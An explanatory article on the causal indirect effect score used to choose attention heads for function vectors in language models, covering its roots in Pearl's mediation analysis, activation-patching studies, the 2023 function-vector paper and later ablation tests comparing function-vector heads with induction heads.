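# The causal indirect effect as the score that selects function-vector heads

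## Indirect effects before function vectors, 2001 to 2022

The causal indirect effect is an estimate of how much an attention head, a small part of a language model, helps the model perform a task. Its main use here is to choose heads for a function vector, which is a single vector, taken from a model's internal activity, that makes the model carry out a task such as giving the opposite of a word. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced both the vector and this way of choosing its heads. The reasoning behind the score comes from an older field, causal mediation analysis, which is the study of how a cause affects an outcome through something in between. Other researchers had applied it to language models from 2020 onwards.

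### What a model does with an antonym prompt

A language model processes a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Given the prompt "big small, hot cold, tall", a capable model gives "short" a high probability, even though the prompt does not include the rule and the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) do not change. Performing a task from examples in the prompt alone is called in-context learning.

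The models in question are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Part of each addition comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. The rest comes from the attention heads, which read from earlier positions and write a vector into the current one. Todd and colleagues write the state of the last token after layer ℓ as

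h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + … + a(ℓ,J)

where m(ℓ) is the output of the MLP and a(ℓ,j) the output of the j-th of J heads. The model computes its prediction from the final state at the last position, in this case the position of "tall". Whatever the pairs "big small" and "hot cold" reveal about the task has to reach that position somehow, and heads are the components that move information between positions. That is why Todd and colleagues confined their search to heads. The plain sum is convenient too, since an experimenter can swap out one term and leave the rest of that layer alone.

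Before 2023, induction heads were the best-known attention heads linked to in-context learning. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and makes that token more likely to come next. If the antonym prompt ended in a second "big", an induction head could copy "small", but it can't copy "short" after "tall" because "short" appears nowhere in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) nonetheless proposed that looser versions of the same mechanism might account for most in-context learning. Its evidence was causal in small models, partly from disabling heads, and mostly correlational in large ones. Later work tested how induction heads relate to the heads behind function vectors.

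Ablation and activation patching are two common ways to find out what a head does. In ablation, the experimenter sets the head's output to zero or to some average value and checks whether "short" loses probability. In activation patching, the experimenter saves the head's output from a run on one prompt, writes it over the head's output in a run on a second prompt, and checks how the prediction changes. A useful second prompt would be "big cold, hot small, tall", where the pairs no longer show the task. If the head's output from the first prompt raises the probability of "short" in the second, then that output carries some information about the task. The 2023 score refines this experiment.

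### Pearl's indirect effect

Setting an intermediate variable to the value it would have had under other circumstances can show how much of an effect passes through that variable. *Direct and Indirect Effects*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2001), gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which also affects the disease, so the question is how much of the drug's benefit comes through the aspirin.

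Direct effects were the easier half. To measure what the drug does apart from the aspirin, hold the aspirin fixed. The same trick fails for the other half, because nothing stands between the drug and the disease that one could hold fixed to block the direct route. Pearl's answer was to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken under the drug. Write x for no treatment and x′ for treatment, M(x) for the aspirin a patient takes under x, and Y(x, m) for the outcome under treatment x and aspirin level m. With E for the average over patients, the natural indirect effect is

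E[Y(x, M(x′))] − E[Y(x, M(x))]

The indirect effect is how much the outcome changes when the cause stays at its starting value and only the mediator changes, to the value it would have taken if the cause had changed. The direct effect is how much the outcome changes when the cause changes and the mediator stays at its original value. For the total effect, both change. The recovery rates in the last column are invented for illustration.

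| Effect | What changes | Formula | Recovery per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Drug, with aspirin following | E[Y(x′, M(x′))] − E[Y(x, M(x))] | 70 − 40 = 30 |
| Direct | Drug only | E[Y(x′, M(x))] − E[Y(x, M(x))] | 55 − 40 = 15 |
| Indirect | Aspirin only | E[Y(x, M(x′))] − E[Y(x, M(x))] | 50 − 40 = 10 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to 25, not 30. The missing five recoveries happen only when drug and aspirin act together. Pearl showed that the two effects sum to the total in linear systems, where each influence is proportional to its cause and the influences simply add. In general, the total equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from treatment back to no treatment. (Here that reverse effect is 50 − 70 = −20, and 10 + 20 = 30.)

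In an extreme case from the same paper, a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, even though the patient recovers only with treatment. Transformers are not linear systems, so a score that changes one head at a time can miss heads in the same way.

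Measuring the effect as Pearl defined it would also require observing the same patient both with and without the drug, a practical problem that the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland had raised in 1992. Much of Pearl's paper is about the assumptions that make an estimate possible anyway. This problem doesn't arise with a language model, because anyone can run the same prompt repeatedly under any intervention.

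### Gender bias in GPT-2

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used this. It treated a change to the prompt as the drug, the model's prediction as the health outcome, and individual neurons and attention heads as the aspirin. Its case study was gender bias, mainly in GPT-2 models.

One of their prompts was "The nurse said that", and the outcome they measured was the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". In their worked example, the model gave "he" about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of roughly 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They expressed the total effect as a proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set that neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man",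 and measured how much the ratio changed.

The experiments on heads used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the farmer, and the intervention changed "she" to "he". The mediator was each head's attention weights, which determine how strongly the head reads from each earlier word. Todd and colleagues later patched what a head writes, which is a different quantity because two heads can read from the same word and pass on different information about it.

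The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. Intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them. The first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5 of the network's 12. For neurons, intervening on about 4% was enough to match the full effect. In a randomly initialised network, the effects were not concentrated in a few heads, so the pattern came from training.

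Vig and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a set of components. One ranks components by their individual effects and takes the top few. The other builds the set step by step, each time adding the component that brings the largest further gain. Function-vector research later adopted the simple ranking, which is safe only if components act more or less independently. Attention heads seemed to, since their individual effects summed to within about 11% of their joint effect in every GPT-2 model tested. Neurons did not, and in GPT-2 small their individual effects summed to 4.0, against a joint effect of 112.3. The results for heads gave some early support for scoring them one by one, though they cover only attention weights, one kind of sentence, and models of at most 1.5 billion parameters.

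### Facts and names

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) started from a damaged run and restored part of the activity from the undamaged one. This reversed the procedure of Vig and colleagues, who had started from an ordinary sentence and inserted activity from an altered one.

Their example was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They ran the model three times:

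1. In the clean run they recorded every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, so that "Seattle" lost probability.
3. In the restored run they kept the noise but reset one internal state to its clean value.

The indirect effect of that state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. This is Pearl's formula, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline x and the clean prompt as x′. It uses a difference in probability where Vig and colleagues used a ratio, and the 2023 score also uses a difference.

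The noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by 18.6 percentage points, averaged over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues tested MLP and attention outputs separately at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. They interpreted this as MLPs recalling the fact and attention heads carrying it forward.

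Later that year, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) mapped the "average causal indirect effect" of states in GPT-J, a model that Todd and colleagues later studied too. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the same method to four masked diffusion models, a newer type, and again found an early site dominated by MLPs and a late one dominated by attention.

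Meng and colleagues measured whole states and layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied individual heads. They examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right name is Mary. The model preferred the right name over the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

Their technique, path patching, replaces a head's output with its output on a matching sentence that has three unrelated names, but only along a chosen route, such as the direct one from the head to the final prediction, which bypasses all other heads. They then measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell, as a difference in logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). Starting at the output, they found three heads that copy the right name there and called them name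 mover heads. They then looked for the heads that affect the name movers, and for the heads that affect those, until their account included 26 heads in seven groups.

Two findings make it harder to rank heads cleanly. Some heads consistently made the right answer less likely. And when Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name mover heads, compensated.

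### Restoring and ablating

A head can matter a great deal and still be dispensable. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguished what different patching experiments test. Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the correct behaviour. Ablating the component, or writing a corrupted activation into a clean run, tests whether it is necessary to maintain that behaviour. Neither result implies the other. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) still describes its two modes of patching between a pair of texts as measures of sufficiency and necessity.

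Their explanation uses logic gates. If a later component needs signals from both of two heads (an AND gate), restoring one head has no effect while the other stays corrupted, but damaging either breaks the behaviour. If the component needs only one of the two signals (an OR gate), restoring either head restores the behaviour, and damaging only one does no harm because the other still supplies a signal. Backup heads resemble the OR gate, and Pearl's aspirin patient is an example of the AND gate.

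In the antonym prompt, two heads might each carry the idea of "opposite" to the position of "tall". Both would score well on restoration, although the model could still answer "short" if it lost one of them. If later layers had to combine a different signal from each head, a ranking by restoration could miss both. A good score also doesn't show that a head is sufficient to produce the answer, because the score measures a change in probability. A head that raises the probability of "short" from 5% to 15% scores fairly well, but the model may still give a different answer.

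The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the missing output. Wang and colleagues found that replacing it with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a typical level of input, so they used its average over a reference set of sentences instead. An average keeps whatever is constant across that set and removes only what varies, so the choice of sentences determines what the experiment removes.

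A component's score also depends on its position in the network. A head's restored output was computed using clean input from every earlier layer, so it can include what other components computed. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies information about "Nobel" forward, and a neuron in the next layer combines it with "Peace". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, but restoring the head alone does not, even though the circuit needs both. A high score can therefore go to a component that passes on a signal produced in earlier layers.

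Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. Meng and colleagues' method is sensitive to the amount of noise, because with slightly less of it the model can recover the right answer without patching. Mismatched pairs give a more controlled comparison. The prompt "big cold, hot small, tall" keeps every word of the original antonym prompt and changes only the pairing. A head that responds to the pairing can score well, but one that responds only to the prompt being a list of English adjectives will score near zero, even if the model could not answer without that head.

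## How the 2023 paper scores heads and builds a function vector

Todd and colleagues released their paper in October 2023 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. The paper begins with an experiment on whole layers. They ran GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on many antonym prompts and averaged its residual stream at the last token after layer 12. Then they gave the model a zero-shot prompt, which contains only the query, and added the average at the same layer. GPT-J produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The last token must therefore carry some information about the task, mixed with other information the model has computed by that layer. They then turned to individual heads to get a cleaner version of the task information.

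### Scoring one head

Each scoring prompt contains ten example pairs followed by a query. The inputs follow "Q:" and the outputs follow "A:", and the prompt ends at the "A:" after the query. All measurements take place at that last token, before the model starts its answer.

The procedure starts with what each head normally writes when the model is doing the task. Todd and colleagues ran the model on clean prompts, kept only those where it ranked the right answer first, and averaged each head's output:

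ā(ℓ,j,t) = (1/|P(t)|) × Σ a(ℓ,j)(p), summed over all p in P(t)

Here t is the task, P(t) is its set of clean prompts, and |P(t)| is the number of prompts in it. The vector a(ℓ,j)(p) is what head j in layer ℓ writes at the last token of prompt p. The average ā(ℓ,j,t) is a vector with the same dimension as the residual stream.

Next come the shuffled-label prompts, where the example outputs no longer match their inputs. The model runs on each of these once as normal, and once more with a single head's output replaced by its clean task average. The causal indirect effect is the difference in the probability of the right answer:

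CIE(ℓ,j | p̃) = f(p̃ | a(ℓ,j) := ā(ℓ,j,t))[y] − f(p̃)[y]

The tilde marks a shuffled prompt, y is the correct answer to its query, and f(p̃)[y] is the probability the model gives y. The sign := means "set to". The intervention directly changes only one head's output, but every later layer computes with the altered residual stream, so the CIE includes the effects of the change through those layers.

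A head's CIE on a prompt can't exceed one minus the probability the model already gives the correct answer, y. If the model can work out the task from scrambled examples and already gives y a probability of 0.9, no head can score above 0.1 on that prompt. Such tasks therefore have less influence on the ranking.

Averaging the CIE over the shuffled prompts of each task, and then over tasks, gives the average indirect effect:

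AIE(ℓ,j) = (1/|T|) × Σ over t in T of [ (1/|P̃(t)|) × Σ over p̃ in P̃(t) of CIE(ℓ,j | p̃) ]

T is the set of tasks, and P̃(t) is the set of shuffled prompts for task t. The table gives an example with one head, two tasks and two shuffled prompts per task. All its probabilities are invented.

| Task | Query | Right answer | Probability, unpatched | Probability, patched | CIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
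| Antonym | tall | short | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Antonym | early | late | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Country to capital | Egypt | Cairo | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Country to capital | Peru | Lima | 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.02 |

The patch uses the head's average output over clean prompts from the same task, so both antonym prompts get one vector and both capital prompts get another. The head's mean causal indirect effect is (0.08 + 0.04)/2 = 0.06 on the antonym prompts and (0.06 − 0.02)/2 = 0.02 on the capital prompts, so its AIE is (0.06 + 0.02)/2 = 0.04. In a real model, that would put the head near the top of the ranking.

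After scoring every head this way, Todd and colleagues collected the highest-scoring ones in a set A. The function vector for task t is the sum of their clean averages:

v(t) = Σ ā(ℓ,j,t), summed over all heads (ℓ,j) in A

The set A is the same for every task, and only the averages differ. The antonym vector and the capital vector therefore come from the same heads, recorded on different prompts.

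### Why the patch uses an average

In Pearl's terms, the shuffled prompt is the baseline x, the clean prompt is x′, and the head's output is the mediator. Pearl's indirect effect would replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with its output on the matching clean prompt, which has the same query and the same examples correctly paired. Todd and colleagues instead used the head's average output over many clean prompts with other queries. The head may never produce exactly that average on any real prompt, so the CIE has the same form as Pearl's indirect effect but is not strictly the same quantity.

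The 2023 paper gives no reason for averaging over queries, but one effect is to favor heads that write the same signal whatever the query. Imagine two heads and 100 clean antonym prompts with 100 different answers. One head writes the same "give the opposite" signal on every prompt, so its average is that signal at full strength. The other writes a signal for the particular answer, such as "short" on one prompt and "late" on another, so its average contains each answer's signal at a hundredth of full strength. Patching in the first average can help with any query, while patching in the second does almost nothing for "short", even though that head's output on the matching clean prompt might have raised the probability of "short" a great deal.

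So the score should favour heads that carry the task over heads that carry the answer to a particular prompt. The separation is imperfect because averaging a head's outputs keeps whatever the answers have in common. Over country-capital prompts, the average for an answer-carrying head would point towards cities in general, which could raise "Cairo" along with every other capital. The shuffled prompts limit this effect because their outputs are also capitals, so the model already predicts a city. In sentiment classification, where the only answers are "positive" and "negative", the average for an answer-carrying head would contain both at substantial strength.

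### Ten heads out of 448

For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used 100 clean prompts and 25 shuffled prompts per task. They ranked the heads using only abstractive tasks, in which the answer does not appear in the prompt. They also required that the model, given ten examples, do better than always giving the most common answer. Eighteen tasks met both conditions.

GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 heads each, or 448 heads. Scoring all of them on 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks takes 448 × 18 × 25 = 201,600 patched runs if each is done singly. By comparison, collecting the clean averages takes only 1,800 runs, and running the shuffled prompts unpatched takes 450. Batching makes the scoring faster, but every patched run still has to be computed. Llama 2 70B has 5,120 heads and over ten times as many parameters, and the same settings require 128,000 patched runs per task.

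Attribution patching can replace most of these runs with a gradient calculation. It estimates how much a small change in each head's output would affect the prediction, then scales that up to the full replacement. This takes one forward and one backward pass per prompt to cover all the heads. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared this shortcut with full patching on Llama-3.1-70B. The two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads, 90% of the top 50 and 91% of the top 150, but the rank correlation between their complete rankings was only 0.60. The lower agreement across the full ranking matters little for a function vector, which uses only the top heads, though the comparison covers a single model. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, replaced the causal score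 with one that needs only a single forward pass.

The AIE ranks the heads but does not determine how many to use. To choose a number, Todd and colleagues built function vectors from different numbers of top-ranked heads and added them to GPT-J on zero-shot prompts. For most of the 18 tasks, the gain in accuracy began to level off at around ten heads, so they used ten, although some tasks continued to improve with more. For larger models, they scaled the number roughly in proportion to the total number of heads in the model.

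| Model | Total heads | Heads kept | Share | Highest AIE | Layer where the vector is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 448 | 10 | 2.2% | 0.053 | 9 of 28 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% | 0.047 | 11 of 32 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% | – | 14 of 40 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% | – | 15 of 44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% | 0.037 | 26 of 80 |

The best head in GPT-J raises the probability of the right answer by only about five percentage points on average. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that AIE scores cluster at zero with a long tail to the right, so only a few heads have a measurable effect. In GPT-J, the high-scoring heads were mostly in the early-middle layers and were fairly consistent from task to task. At the last token, they attended mainly to the example outputs, a pattern similar to that of induction heads.

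Later researchers have mostly kept the procedure but changed some of the numbers. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, kept the 100 clean and 25 shuffled prompts and used 20 heads in newer models of several sizes. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) averaged the score over 37 tasks with 100 prompts each. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) took 100 heads from each of several models. One was Llama 2 7B, where Todd and colleagues had used 20 and where 100 is nearly a tenth of all the heads. I doubt that using 100 is harmless in every model, since a larger set includes heads whose individual effects are close to zero.

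### Putting the vector back

To use a function vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ) + v(t)

The function vector combines outputs from heads at different depths, but it is inserted at a single layer. One of the ten heads selected in GPT-J is in layer 24, yet its average output is added at layer 9 with the rest. Todd and colleagues justified this by noting that every layer adds to the same running sum, so nearby layers share a common vector space. They cited earlier work in which swapping adjacent layers of a transformer changed little, but layers 9 and 24 are 15 layers apart.

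They therefore also tried adding each head's average at that head's own layer. In GPT-J, this matched the ordinary function vector on all six tasks with shuffled prompts. With zero-shot prompts, it matched on most tasks but did worse on English-to-French translation and better on putting verbs into the past tense. Moving the outputs to one layer seems to reduce performance only slightly overall.

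The depth of that layer matters more. Function vectors worked best when added in the early and middle layers, and their effect fell sharply about two-thirds of the way through the model. Todd and colleagues took this as a sign that the vector triggers later computation rather than supplying the answer directly. One-third depth is a rule of thumb that worked well in their models, but Davidson and colleagues found that it appeared to be a poor choice for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

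The score and the vector also involve different interventions. Scoring replaces one head's output on a shuffled prompt. Applying the function vector adds the averages of all the selected heads together, on top of their existing outputs, and often on a prompt with no examples. A high AIE is evidence about a head acting alone, so backup heads and AND gates are a problem here too. The curve used to choose ten heads came from tests of groups, but only groups taken in order from the top of the ranking.

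### What the selected heads could do

The main results cover six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals of countries, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the model answered correctly after ten clean examples, so each percentage is roughly the share of the model's existing ability that the vector recovers. Dropping this filter made little difference.

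| Model | Prompt | No vector | Whole-layer average | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Zero-shot | 5.5% | 9.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | Shuffled-label | 39.1% | 79.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | Zero-shot | 6.7% | – | 57.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | Shuffled-label | 32.5% | – | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | Zero-shot | 8.2% | – | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled-label | 52.3% | – | 96.5% |

The zero-shot rows are more impressive because those prompts contain no hint of the task. With shuffled labels, GPT-J was already right 39.1% of the time, and even the whole-layer average raised that to 79.5%.

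The ten selected heads gave a far better zero-shot result than a whole layer's average state at the last token, which supports selecting heads. It gives weaker support for this particular ranking, because the comparison did not include ten heads chosen by another rule. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, released on the same day, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) took the whole state at one layer, computed with a dummy query so that it would not depend on the real one, and wrote it over the corresponding state in a zero-shot run. Across seven models, this preserved about 80–90% of ordinary in-context accuracy without selecting any heads, so the layer average's poor zero-shot result may be partly due to adding a state instead of overwriting one.

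Tasks that played no part in the ranking are a better test of it. Todd and colleagues tried extractive tasks, where the answer is in the prompt, such as picking the fruit out of a list of animals or finding a person's name in a sentence. Although the ranking came from abstractive tasks alone, GPT-J extracted the right item much more often with the vectors than without them. Across 34 additional tasks of both kinds, adding the vector on zero-shot prompts gave an average accuracy of 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B.

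The vectors also worked in prompts with different formats. Todd and colleagues extracted them using the "Q:" and "A:" template and tested them in GPT-J on 20 others, which used different labels, arrows or line breaks. Adding the vector raised average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0% on zero-shot prompts and from 32.3% to 76.2% on shuffled prompts. Accuracy with the vector varied widely, and both averages were lower than with the original template. In ordinary sentences such as 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector raised the rate of correct antonyms from 1.5% to 55.2%. The selected heads evidently carry more than the layout of the prompts. However, the test changed only the prompts that received the vector, so it does not show whether extracting from a different format would have led to the same heads.

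The function vector had little effect on GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy on four tasks: putting a first letter into lower case, naming an athlete's sport, giving a synonym, and classifying sentiment. One possible reason is that every task uses the same set of heads. A head with a CIE of 0.18 on one task and zero on the other 17 would have an AIE of 0.01, so it would rank below a head with a CIE of 0.02 on every task. The top heads are consistent across tasks, which suggests that such task-specific heads are unusual, but they could still matter for a few tasks.

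Accuracy can also miss an effect, because it counts only the model's first choice. When Todd and colleagues added the English-to-French vector to a prompt with "wolf", the model still gave a wrong answer, but the log-probability of "lou", the beginning of "loup", rose by 6.3, which multiplies its probability by more than 500. Accuracy could miss an effect with synonyms too, since a word often has several good answers and the test accepts only one.

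## Tests of the selected heads, 2023 to 2025

A high AIE does not show that a model needs a head when the examples are unshuffled. A simpler concern was that the ranking had only rediscovered induction heads, because GPT-J's top ten heads attend to the example outputs much as induction heads would.

### Induction heads in GPT-J's top ten

Todd and colleagues checked for this with sequences of repeated random tokens. These sequences demonstrate no task, so a head can do well on them only by matching the repetition.

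Three of the ten heads scored high. They are in layers 8, 12 and 24, and put 49%, 56% and 31% of their attention on the token that had followed the earlier occurrence. Induction heads therefore contribute to GPT-J's function vectors. Several of the other heads attended to the example outputs in task prompts but did not show the induction pattern on random tokens, and some heads with strong induction behaviour had a low AIE. The check compared two scores without removing any heads from the model, so it did not show which heads in-context learning depends on.

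### Probability or logit difference

A month before the function-vector paper came out, Zhang and Nanda (2023) examined how much patching results depend on the choice of outcome in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. One of their test cases was the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, for which Wang and colleagues had already identified the important heads. Zhang and Nanda patched heads one at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

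When they corrupted the sentences by swapping names, logit difference picked out both of the heads known to push strongly against the right name, but probability picked out only one. They recommended logit difference partly for this reason. A probability can't fall below zero, so if the right answer starts at 2%, a head that suppresses it can't score below −0.02.

The same compression affects helpful heads. If a patch adds 1 to the logit of the right answer and leaves every other logit alone, an answer at 1% rises to 2.7%, one at 50% to 73%, and one at 90% to 96%. The CIE is then 0.017, 0.23 or 0.06 for the same change in logit. Tasks where the right answer has a middling probability on shuffled prompts therefore have the most influence on the AIE. This is probably a bigger problem for building function vectors than the missed suppressors, since the method keeps only heads with high positive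 scores anyway. Zhang and Nanda did not study function-vector heads, so their results don't show how much the ranking would change with another outcome measure.

Logit difference is also awkward to apply here because it needs a specific wrong answer to compare with the right one. In the names task that answer is "John", but a shuffled antonym prompt ending in "tall" has no obvious equivalent. Later work has often reported more than one measure. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) used both logits and probabilities to study multiple-choice questions, on the grounds that they give complementary information. *Beyond Patching* (2026) added a difference in probabilities because raw logits can mislead, for instance when neighbouring words in the vocabulary receive much of the probability.

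Two other results bear on the 2023 score. Zhang and Nanda found that random noise and swapped words led to different sets of important heads, and they suspected that noise pushes a model into states it never normally enters. Todd and colleagues' prompts should largely avoid that problem because shuffled labels are ordinary words in ordinary positions. The second result is that nearly every head that patching flagged as important belonged to the known circuit, but patching found at most one of the three name mover heads with either probability or logit difference, so scoring heads one at a time can give few false positives and still miss many important heads.

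### Removing heads from twelve models

The fullest test of whether models depend on their high-scoring heads is *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt (2025). They compared FV heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models, and Llama 2 7B. They ranked every head twice, by its AIE and by an induction score based on repeated random tokens, and took the top 2% of each list.

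The lists of FV heads and induction heads had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. Todd and colleagues reported a higher overlap in GPT-J, three in ten, but they counted heads with relatively high induction scores, a looser standard than the top 2%. The two scores were still related. In most models, the typical FV head was at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the typical induction head was about as high for AIE. FV heads also tended to be in slightly deeper layers than induction heads.

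This correlation can confound an ablation experiment, because removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore spared the top 2% of FV heads when ablating induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when ablating FV heads. They ablated between 1% and 20% of all heads, replacing each ablated head's output with its average over the task prompts. To keep selection separate from testing, they scored heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, with ten examples in each prompt.

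Without exclusion, removing FV heads hurt accuracy most, followed by removing induction heads and then random heads. With exclusion, in models above 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still hurt it substantially. The gap between FV heads and induction heads widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

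So, at least in these models, much of few-shot performance depends on having the group of heads that Todd and colleagues' score selects. The finding also held when Yin and Steinhardt replaced these heads' outputs with zeros or with the output of another random head, so it isn't explained by what an average preserves.

The negative result for induction heads is less certain. Backup heads may hide some of the damage, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that they compensate for about 70% of a lost effect. Exclusion is also fairly imprecise, because an FV head just outside the top 2% for induction counts as a non-induction head even though it may do a good deal of induction.

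### A different measure of in-context learning

These results seem to contradict Olsson and colleagues, who proposed induction heads as the main source of in-context learning. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups measured different things. Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th, which Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference. A model can predict later tokens better by picking up repeated names and phrases, even when the text contains no task to infer from examples.

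Yin and Steinhardt measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts, again with exclusion. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing FV heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads. Induction heads evidently matter for an ability that researchers have called in-context learning, but function vectors reproduce a different ability.

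### How FV heads form during training

The Pythia models come with saved copies from different stages of training, and Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads in eight copies of each model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while FV heads appeared at around step 16,000 and grew stronger until the end of training. Many heads that ended up as FV heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their AIE rose, but no heads changed from FV heads to induction heads.

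Yin and Steinhardt offered two conjectures. The first is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads, and that some of them become FV heads once the model can learn the more effective FV mechanism. The one-way change from induction heads to FV heads supports this, as does the small effect of removing the remaining induction heads from a trained model. But the conjecture doesn't explain the origin of the FV heads that had low induction scores throughout training.

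In the second explanation, an FV head combines induction with some other mechanism, and its induction score falls only because its attention becomes more varied. That would account for the correlation between the scores. But it fits poorly with the ablations, where removing FV heads without strong induction behaviour still did substantial damage. If FV heads relied on induction, removing those heads should have done less damage.

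The first conjecture looks somewhat better supported, but it is still speculation. Yin and Steinhardt suggested a direct test as future work, which is to suppress induction heads during training and see whether FV heads still form. Their timeline also complicates any account based on FV heads alone, because few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, well before FV heads did. Something else must have produced those first gains, and induction heads are the obvious candidate.

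### Why raw scores do not compare across models

Llama 2 7B and the smallest Pythia model had very low AIE scores in Yin and Steinhardt's experiments. Yet removing Llama 2's FV heads reduced its accuracy, and adding its function vector to shuffled prompts recovered most of the accuracy it had with clean ones. Llama 2 7B's top score was close to GPT-J's in Todd and colleagues' results. Yin and Steinhardt's average also included extractive tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

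Pythia 1B and 1.4B had the highest AIE scores. Both have unusually wide heads for their size, so each head may be able to carry more of the signal. Across all 12 models, AIE showed no clear trend with size, but removing FV heads did more damage relative to removing induction heads as model size increased. An AIE of 0.05 can place a head near the top of its own model's ranking, but AIE is a poor guide to whether one model relies on FV heads more than another.

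### Heads found by a learned mask

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) adjusted all the heads at once instead of testing them one at a time. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and trained the gates to make the correct text as likely as possible while keeping the model's weights fixed. The method needs no scrambled prompts.

A gate near 1 can mean either that the head is useful or that it makes no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore fitted the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once towards 0. Only the gates of heads that make no difference should end near 1 in the first fit and near 0 in the second.

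| Role of head | Gate under pressure towards 1 | Gate under pressure towards 0 | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | Little change |

Nam and colleagues compared these roles with AIE in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the six main tasks from the 2023 paper. Heads with an AIE more than three standard deviations above the mean had significantly higher facilitation scores than the rest. They had predicted that heads with a high AIE would have high facilitation scores, but not the reverse. They describe causal mediation as precise but not very sensitive, meaning that the heads it selects are usually relevant but it misses other relevant ones. Zhang and Nanda's result with name movers was similar.

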